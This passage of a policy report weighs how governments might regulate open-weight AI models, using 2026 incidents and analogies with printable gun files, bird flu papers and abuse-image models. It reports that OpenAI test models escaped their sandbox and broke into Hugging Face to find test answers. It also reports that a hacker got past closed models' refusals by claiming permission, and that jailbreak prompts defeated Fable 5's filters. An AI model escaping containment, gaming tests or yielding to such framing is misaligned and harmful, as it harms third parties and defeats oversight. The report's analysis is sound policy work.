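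South Korea's position also limits the comparison. It had little to gain from restricting release, because a Korean law could not have stopped DeepSeek or Zhipu from publishing weights in China. The United States or China could restrict its own developers, but the Korean case offers almost no evidence about whether either would. The lack of a restriction on use is somewhat more informative, because South Korea could have barred its own organisations and hosting companies from running Chinese models. But a ban would not have stopped an attacker whose main server was in Hong Kong, so officials could have rejected it as useless against this threat without opposing such bans in general.

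## What followed the 2026 alarms over closed models?

Two alarms in the summer of 2026 concerned closed models from American companies, so the United States, unlike South Korea, had direct power over the developers. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models after learning of a way to bypass their safeguards. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model repository.

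These cases help test the forecast that a disaster traced to an open-weight model would mainly restrict open release. If governments also respond to trouble with closed models by imposing export controls and narrow rules, similar measures after an open-weight disaster would not show that openness was the reason. The forecast becomes more plausible if governments treat closed models much more gently.

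### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking.

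Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order came in a letter to one company rather than a published rule. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. This was the cut-off that alarmed South Korean security companies.

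The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. With those prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon alerted senior White House officials on the day of the order. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that it had heard of no harm from any such bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop almost all new releases.

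Anthropic later gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all three found the same flaws, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every model the company tested could also write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. If the results are right, though, the government stopped a closed model over something that people could already do with a downloaded one, so openness can hardly explain the decision.

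The Commerce Department eased the order on June 26 by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. The department withdrew the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter the company's agreement to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. An Anthropic customer had sued to overturn the order, but the episode produced no general rule.

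Officials may have cared more about speed than about the choice of target. The department needed no new law to send the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one. But the letter worked only because Anthropic could still withdraw the models, which it could not have done with published weights.

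The order is also a bad sign for developers of open-weight models in the United States. The Commerce Department considered a narrow way around unusually strong safeguards enough reason to stop a model. An open-weight model with the same capabilities would fail that standard as soon as its developer published it, since users can remove its safeguards altogether. The June case shows that a government may impose export controls even when no open weights are involved, but an open-weight developer might not be treated as leniently as Anthropic, which had to add a new filter and make a list of promises.

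### What people made of GLM-5.2

Zhipu gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the order. It released the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Many saw the launch as a response to Washington. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it the market's reply and argue that customers abroad will prefer models the US government cannot switch off.

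Zhipu advertised this advantage, promising "no regional limits" in its description of the model on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention a Japanese developer, Sakana, which offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, writes that past strict American controls on goods such as night-vision equipment and commercial satellites encouraged buyers to go elsewhere, even for inferior products. He does not think loose controls are the answer, because they let the technology reach hostile countries.

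The timing of the launch is weak evidence for this argument. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 well before June 12, so the order could have changed only the launch date or the advertising. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, suggests another motive in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. Days earlier, researchers had objected to a safeguard in Fable 5 that secretly gave some of them a weaker model's answers, and Lambert thought Zhipu wanted to take advantage of their anger. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of the use of top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, but that share had been growing since late 2024, long before the order.

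Lambert thought the US government might eventually declare a particular Chinese model unsafe for the public. The government had treated a model with Mythos-level abilities as too dangerous for general release, and Chinese developers were getting closer to those abilities with models that anyone could download.

### Who broke into Hugging Face?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model the agent was running on, and mentions a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight model as possibilities.

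On July 21, OpenAI (2026) admitted that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests so that it could measure the most they could do. The models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

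Public suspicion seems to have stayed vague in the five days between these announcements. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, on July 20. He believed his team had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved, so he still assumed the attackers were human. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* points out that an OpenAI executive, Dean Ball, had argued against open-weight releases on July 17, but Ball was writing about Kimi K3, not the breach. Nobody in government appears to have blamed an open-weight model for the attack or proposed restricting such models because of it.

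This is mild evidence against the forecast, because the victim had publicly said an open-weight model might be responsible, and no campaign against open release followed. But the damage was small, and five days is a short time for politicians to react.

The case also shows how much investigators can depend on a closed developer. Hugging Face could not identify the model even with a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the July 11 intrusion. No developer could have confirmed the use of a private copy of an open-weight model.

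### An open-weight model as a defensive tool

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the agent's actions with hosted frontier models. They refused because the log was full of real attack commands and the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies the models that refused as Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and none of the attacker's data or the credentials referenced in it left the company.

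A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had added the stricter filter that helped end the export order. It is unclear whether this filter blocked Hugging Face's requests, because Fable 5 already had very broad filters at launch. Still, defenders and attackers often need the same help from a model, so a government that demands stronger safeguards on closed models may make them less useful for defence.

Supporters of open models used the incident to argue their case. Delangue told Forlini that open models allowed the team to work "without asking anyone's permission". NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, who argued that a company under attack needs a nearly equal model within hours or even minutes. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a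 US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused to help. The consultant Brian Williamson used the case in an article for CEPA, a think tank, to argue against hasty AI rules of any kind.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, concluded instead that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. That would have helped Hugging Face without anyone publishing weights.

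The attack gave an argument to those who wanted to restrict open-weight models. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expects open-weight models to be capable of a similar attack soon. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for a test, and anyone can permanently remove them from a downloaded model. Uren still opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models, because defenders need them and American companies were not offering a substitute.

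Delangue's business depends on open models, and the case proves a little less than he suggests. Hugging Face needed a model that would accept attack data and run on its own servers. A closed developer can meet the first need by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI did add Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. The second need is harder to meet. A developer could license weights privately to approved defenders, but smaller organisations would probably miss out, and any recipient could leak the files. In its own account, Hugging Face was more moderate than many of its supporters, saying it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

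The story would still matter in a debate about a ban, because opponents could point to an American company that had needed a Chinese open-weight model in an emergency. That example is likely to persuade more lawmakers than general claims about openness and innovation.

### The kill switch bill

Much of the criticism after the breach was about OpenAI's conduct. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of a rogue AI eased some of the pressure on the company. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill about control over closed models.

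The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the breach publicized the bill but did not prompt it. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require certain companies to be able to suspend users and shut down their models. The companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

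The bill would apply to a company only if it met three conditions:

- The computing power used to develop its system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August 6 interview with CNBC that the "AI Kill Switch" bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because their developers cannot fix them once people have downloaded and changed them, but he left open the possibility of including them in an alert system later. Lieu seems to have left these models out because he had no workable remedy, not because he thought they were safe. After a disaster, the same difficulty could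 lead lawmakers to conclude that they have to act before a model is published.

The exemption may also be less complete than Lieu suggested. The department would have to update the bill's main definitions every year, considering, among other things, how developers make their weights available. And a company that earned enough from hosting a large open-weight model might meet all three conditions.

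It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the break-in took place outside the test. It is also doubtful whether the bill would cover deliberate misuse, as in the South Korean thefts, because most of the incidents it lists involve models that evade control or act in ways nobody intended.

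By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and he was due to join the House Democratic leadership in January. A rival bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers. Its sponsors were still revising how far it would override state laws.

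In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy was about to introduce his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators from both parties expected no AI bill to advance. The Democratic senator Mark Warner explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Evidently neither the June alarm nor the July breach had been enough to make the Senate act.

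### The White House's voluntary reviews

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security on June 2, before either alarm. It asked developers to voluntarily let the government test their most advanced models for hacking skills, with access up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order explicitly ruled out a licensing system. The Stimson Center links it to an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected companies because it was good at finding and exploiting flaws. A closed model had thus led an administration that disliked AI regulation to start reviewing new models, without any disaster.

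The voluntary approach was partly compulsory. The export order came ten days later, and Forlini reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could show that its safeguards were strong enough. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight would think carefully before refusing.

In early August the White House implemented the June order with a framework for the reviews. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models voluntarily and that the White House does not plan to publish the document. The document states that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear domination by a few closed American companies more than Chinese competition. A simpler explanation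 is that the framework depends on developers cooperating before release, which Chinese developers were unlikely to do. The administration was considering separate measures against them in the dispute over Kimi K3. The framework still appears to be voluntary and to cover only closed models.

After trouble with closed models, both the kill switch bill and the framework dealt with closed models. This could support the forecast, since officials might likewise respond to trouble with an open-weight model by writing rules for open-weight models alone. But the choice of remedy probably explains much of the pattern. A shutdown order is useful only if the developer still controls the model. Testing before release would work for both kinds, but the administration chose to leave open-weight models out of it even though it knew they were only months behind. That choice suggests some resistance to restricting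 them, at least while they have not caused a disaster.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union could use an existing law, the AI Act. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. These rules require developers to assess risks, test their models and report serious incidents. Possible targets included OpenAI as well as Anthropic and Meta, which by early August had also reported that their models had hacked other companies during security tests.

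If the Commission decided that such failures of testing and containment broke the AI Act, it would be applying rules that predate the attacks. It would not need a new law on closed or open-weight models.

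## How have governments treated other dangerous files that anyone could copy?

Governments have already had to decide how to handle dangerous information that had been published or was about to be. Three useful comparisons to open weights are computer files for printing a gun, a scientific paper on bird flu, and image models that offenders adapt to make child sexual abuse imagery. None of these cases began with a sudden disaster, so they are better evidence of which legal tools officials choose than of how officials behave under pressure.

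### The letter about the Liberator

On May 5, 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a pistol that people could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the State Department demanded on May 8 that Wilson take down the Liberator files and nine others. Officials were reacting to the publication itself, not to a crime committed with the gun.

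The department relied on arms export law, which covers "technical data" such as blueprints as well as weapons. Foreigners can download files from a public website, so the department treated posting a file there as a possible export. Courthouse News quotes from the letter, which also named designs for a silencer adapter and an anti-tank warhead. The department had not yet decided whether the law covered these files, but it told Wilson to treat them as controlled in the meantime and remove them from public access "immediately". The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 worked in much the same way.

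Wilson took the files off his servers, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. TCT Magazine's *The Liberator De-Liberated* found copies circulating on file-sharing sites. Wilson told Forbes that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard".

He and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, then sued the State Department (Snopes, 2018). Their case raised a free-speech question that courts had faced in the 1990s over encryption code. The courts refused to suspend the department's restrictions while the case continued, but in the summer of 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish. Several states sued to stop this, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's main terms the day before Wilson planned to put the files back online.

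### The 2020 rule on gun files

In January 2020 the administration moved most ordinary firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser export controls. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020) explains that the list was meant for items that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage or have an inherently military function. As a side effect, the move would have freed the gun files from export controls, because Commerce's rules generally do not cover published software.

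Commerce closed this gap in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) with an exception that keeps certain gun files under export control even after publication. According to the law firm Wiley's *Departments of State and Commerce Issue Final Rules Amending Export Regulations*, posting a file online requires a licence only if the file is ready for direct insertion into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a firearm's frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun. A written description or an ordinary drawing does not meet that condition.

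Opponents thought even this was too weak. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued and won an injunction, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). Publishers had to treat the files as munitions under the State Department's rules until April 2021, when the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction, ruling that Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision. The change took full effect on May 26, 2021, eight years after the first letter, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2021). eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* still contained the exception in August 2026.

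The rule binds people under US jurisdiction who post the files. It places no new duty on gun manufacturers or the makers of 3D printers, and because it is an export control, it does not stop one American from giving a file to another inside the country. The restrictions also did not stop the designs from spreading. State attorneys general (2020) complained in April that Defense Distributed was again offering the Liberator and other weapons on its website. One of the most widely copied later designs came from a man in Germany, whom the American rule could hardly have stopped.

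### Why the gun rule could be a template for weights

The same regulations would govern an American export control on model weights, and they generally exclude published material. The gun rule shows that the Commerce Department can make an exception for one class of file without a new law from Congress. A similar exception could keep the weights of any model above a set level of cyber capability under export control even if the developer published them. In practice, the developer would then need a licence to publish them.

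The gun rule's definition of files would also suit model weights. It depends on what a machine can do with a file, so officials need not prove that the publisher meant harm. Weights are also ready for a computer to load and run. A similar rule could restrict weights but not research papers about the model, so it would be easier to defend against the complaint that the government was censoring science.

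Setting the threshold would be much harder. An engineer can tell from a gun file whether a printer will turn it into a receiver. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it is above a certain level of hacking skill, and the results depend on the tests, the number of attempts and the software around the model. The government would need to specify all of this in the rule or leave it to an agency's judgement, which developers could challenge as arbitrary.

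Such an exception would meet this report's test for a restriction on open release. Closed developers could keep serving foreign customers unless the government issued a separate order like the one Anthropic received.

### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar study awaiting publication. Nobody had misused either result, but some people feared that the full papers would help someone make a weapon or cause a pandemic.

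The American response began in December 2011, when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the most sensitive details. The board could not compel them to do so, and it reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the papers.

The Dutch government was stricter. A presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, says the American debate surprised the government, which saw an export licence as "the only instrument available". On March 7, 2012, the health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). No European government had previously required scientists to get an export permit before submitting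 a manuscript to an international journal.

Fouchier at first refused to apply for the export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes that he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on April 27, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published his paper that June. Kawaoka's had appeared in *Nature* in early May without a Dutch licence.

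Erasmus went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, reasoning that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules against the spread of biological weapons (DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013)). CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* took the ruling to mean that similar Dutch studies would also need licences. But in mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling because Fouchier had already received his licence, which had left the lower court nothing to decide. The appeal court did not decide whether a government may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

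The licence bound one research team and delayed its paper by a few weeks at most. It did nothing to stop people copying the paper after publication. The more lasting American measure, introduced in March 2012, applied earlier in the process by requiring reviews of federally funded research on a list of dangerous pathogens, whether or not the scientists planned to publish. The nearest equivalent in AI policy would be a duty on all developers to assess a model during training.

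### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

In the third case, the harm was already happening. Offenders train ordinary image models further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). They also sell the results to one another. This training generally requires a copy of the weights, which is why freely downloadable models matter here. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse imagery, discovered one web page linking to adapted models that could reproduce the likeness of 128 named victims.

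The images were already illegal in Britain, but the models adapted to make them were not. In February 2025 the government introduced a bill to close that gap, almost two years after the IWF first found offenders sharing instructions. The bill became law on April 29, 2026. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply one. The definition of "thing" covers programs, electronic information and online services, so it includes model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

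The offence depends on the tool's purpose. A company that publishes a general image model does not commit it merely because others could adapt the model for abuse, and the Home Office promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Someone who uses an unmodified model to make abuse images breaks the older law on images instead. The offence also covers closed services built to make such images, so a developer can commit it without publishing any weights.

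Both individuals and companies can commit the offence (Osborne Clarke, 2026). A hosting company is protected if it did not know what a user had uploaded, but once it knows, it must promptly remove the model or disable access. Model repositories therefore do not have to inspect every upload. For acts committed abroad, the law applies only to British nationals and organisations, so it does not cover a foreigner who uploads an adapted model from another country.

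The offence did not take effect when the Act passed. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers set the starting date, and the official text of Part 5 doesn't give one. In October, bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) described adapting or distributing such models as already illegal. Ministers may have brought the offence into force by then, or the description may rest only on the Act having passed. A group of related provisions, including some on tools for making fake intimate images, took effect on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

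The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These figures don't show whether the new offence works, because it was not in force for most of that period, and part of the rise may come from better detection. They also don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones. In response, the IWF called for binding laws requiring technology companies to build AI systems that cannot produce this material. Such laws would apply to all developers, but open-weight developers would find them much harder to meet.

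### Licences, narrow bans and offences for misuse

In the gun and flu cases, the first binding measure targeted publication and left the duties of others in the field unchanged. This matches the forecast for open-weight models. British lawmakers instead made it a crime to adapt or supply tools for a criminal purpose, without restricting publication.

Whether the files had already spread may explain much of the difference. The State Department acted within three days, when containing the files still seemed possible, and the Dutch government acted before the paper was out. By the time Britain legislated, capable image models had been freely available for years, and a ban on publishing them would not have removed the copies offenders were using. After a disaster with an open-weight model, lawmakers could do little about the released model except punish misuse and make hosts remove dangerous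 versions, but they could still stop the publication of its successor.

The first response also depended on which powers governments already had. The State Department and the Dutch government used export law because it already covered information and required no vote. Britain had no suitable law and took more than three years after the IWF's first findings to pass one. This pattern fits the South Korean response and the June 2026 order to Anthropic, and it suggests that the first American measure after a disaster would be an export control. There is less reason to think the control would last. The Dutch licence was an obstacle for only weeks, and the American government reversed its position on gun files after about five years, then later partly restored the restriction.

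Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, especially when each is well known because a government acted. Governments have left many other dangerous publications alone, and those decisions rarely lead to a court case or a new law.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A printable gun file has essentially one use, so a government can restrict it with little effect on anyone else. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in software can also help repair them, and it may translate letters or summarise medical records too. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack. A licence requirement would therefore affect many more lawful users than the gun rule does, and more companies would lobby against it.

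The British approach would also be harder to apply to hacking. Training a model on abuse imagery leaves little doubt about its purpose, but security companies legitimately build tools that break into computers. ARTEX was a program for security testing before someone used it against South Korean banks. Britain already makes it a crime to make or supply tools intended for computer crime. That law could cover a model fine-tuned and sold for that purpose, but it would not obviously cover an ordinary model that an attacker had downloaded unchanged.

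In other ways a release restriction could work better for models than it did for guns. A hobbyist can design a pistol at home, but only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, so a government has fewer publishers to watch. An old model also becomes less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find, whereas a gun design stays about as dangerous as when it was posted. Withholding newer models could therefore reduce the danger even while the old weights stay in circulation. This advantage depends on controlling the companies that publish the newer models, and the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

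To misuse the flu paper, someone would need a laboratory, materials and years of training. A model can provide much of the skill an attacker needs, as the South Korean thefts suggest, and the attacker can rent the computers. Officials who were willing to require a licence for the paper might see a stronger case for licensing model weights, which many more people could use.

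## What would push lawmakers toward open release, and what toward all developers?

None of the cases involving guns, flu and abuse images began with a sudden disaster. After such a disaster, officials would face frightened voters and many people with proposals. Political scientists have studied how such shocks affect policy, and three of their ideas help predict who would get new duties after an attack that used an open-weight model.

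### What shocks do to policy

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* defines a focusing event as a sudden calamity that makes citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The publisher's description of the book contrasts two of these events. The damage from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 was highly visible, and public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 were intangible, the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised, and the accident led to less change.

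An attack that closed hospitals would, on this account, move Congress more than one that quietly copied millions of records. Polarisation could slow the response, and the argument over open-weight models was already bitter by July 2026. But a disaster's visibility is weak evidence of whom a new law would bind. Congress can regulate an industry and punish one offender in the same law, as it did in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Act required double hulls and spill plans across the tanker industry. It also barred from Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since March 1989, which in practice meant the *Exxon Valdez*.

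John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* covers the choice of remedy more fully. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his account as separate streams of problems, policies and politics. Occasionally a window opens in which someone can join the three. Advocates seldom have time to design a remedy while the window is open, so they put forward one they prepared earlier. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention may shift to another problem.

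On Kingdon's account, the response to an AI disaster would depend heavily on which proposal was finished, had sponsors and could pass, and often there would be no major response. Birkland (2018) considers Kingdon's idea of a focusing event too broad, but agrees that events help advocates by making their arguments more effective. An attack with an open-weight model would clearly help opponents of open release in this way. It could also help people who want to regulate every laboratory, if they had warned about the ability that the attackers used.

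In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), Deborah Stone argued that political opponents compete to explain what caused a problem because the explanation settles who has to change. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists her four kinds of story. In an accidental story, nobody is at fault for the harm. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused it. In an inadvertent story, people acted deliberately but did not foresee or prevent the harm. In a mechanical story, an intermediary, such as a programmed machine, carries out someone's will.

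Several of these stories would fit an AI attack. Officials who told the intentional story would pursue the attacker. Those who told the mechanical story, in which a model carried out a criminal's orders, would turn their attention to everyone who builds such models. The inadvertent story could be about a developer that published weights too carelessly, which would suggest requiring a licence to publish. It could equally be about a bank that left a known flaw unrepaired, which is roughly how South Korean regulators saw their case. The facts would limit which story officials could tell. A publisher that had ignored a warning from its own testers would be much easier to blame than one that had delayed a release to improve its safeguards.

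### The case against open release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 from technology companies that support open-weight models, concedes the models' main weakness: developers can't control weights after releasing them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A lawmaker who wanted to prevent a second disaster would therefore have to act before the next model came out.

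A closed model can also do serious damage before its developer notices, which is a reason to test all models early. But once a model's weights are published, nobody can correct a flaw that testers missed, so even a law that required the same tests of every developer might need a stricter standard for open release.

Removable safeguards would be easier to explain at a hearing. In a Tech Policy Press article, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

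MacCarthy objects that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. This objection is weak because both methods are harder to use against an attentive developer. The developer can monitor its fine-tuning customers, and large-scale distillation takes many accounts. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

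*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) offers a better reply. The hacker who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies met almost no resistance. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker toned down the request, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted. Uren argues that this happened because a model cannot tell criminal hacking from legitimate security testing without knowing what the user intends. Removing the safeguards may therefore not have helped an attacker much, at least for this kind of crime.

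A regulator also has nobody to give orders to once private copies are circulating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model in any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks. MacCarthy thinks supporters of open release exaggerate the difficulty of enforcement. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. Pressure on platforms would probably stop many casual offenders, but it would do little against a state hacking group that had saved its own copy.

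In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking that costs billions of dollars, after which "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He thinks an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would also be enough to prompt a ban. He bases this on how people resist preparing for disasters but react strongly afterwards, as they did after the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face breach.

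These examples are better evidence that lawmakers would react strongly than that they would ban open release. The Hugging Face breach involved closed models, and Congress had passed no law in response by late November. In the anthrax case, Alexander expects the government to "ban everything", which might include closed models. He also reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and he would rather wait than campaign for a ban. If he is right about the organisations, a ban on open release lacks the committed sponsor that Kingdon's account requires, unless that sponsor is in government or industry.

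### Who has asked for a ban?

Some officials did have plans ready. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published on July 20, 2026, lists four that the administration had considered the year before:

- The Commerce Department could have put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.
- Security agencies could have issued a warning that discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
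- An executive order could have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce could have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four ideas. By July 2026, some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and the ideas were gaining support again.

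These plans are the sort of ready-made solution that Kingdon had in mind, but they concerned Chinese models. None would have stopped an American company from publishing weights, so none would count as a general restriction on open release. The administration favours American companies' open models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Mowshowitz also quotes a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed with several laboratories how to help American open models catch up with Chinese ones. If officials turned to existing plans after a disaster, they would find more ways to restrict the use of foreign models than to restrict publication at home.

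In the same Axios article, a source close to the administration said that leading AI laboratories or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The article also quotes David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI from outside, who wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

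The laboratories deny wanting a ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 27 statement that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing", and Fortune (2026) reported that he made his opposition to a ban clear without quite stating it. Anthropic did not sign the open letter. OpenAI and Google were missing from it at first and signed days later, after their absence had made the news (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

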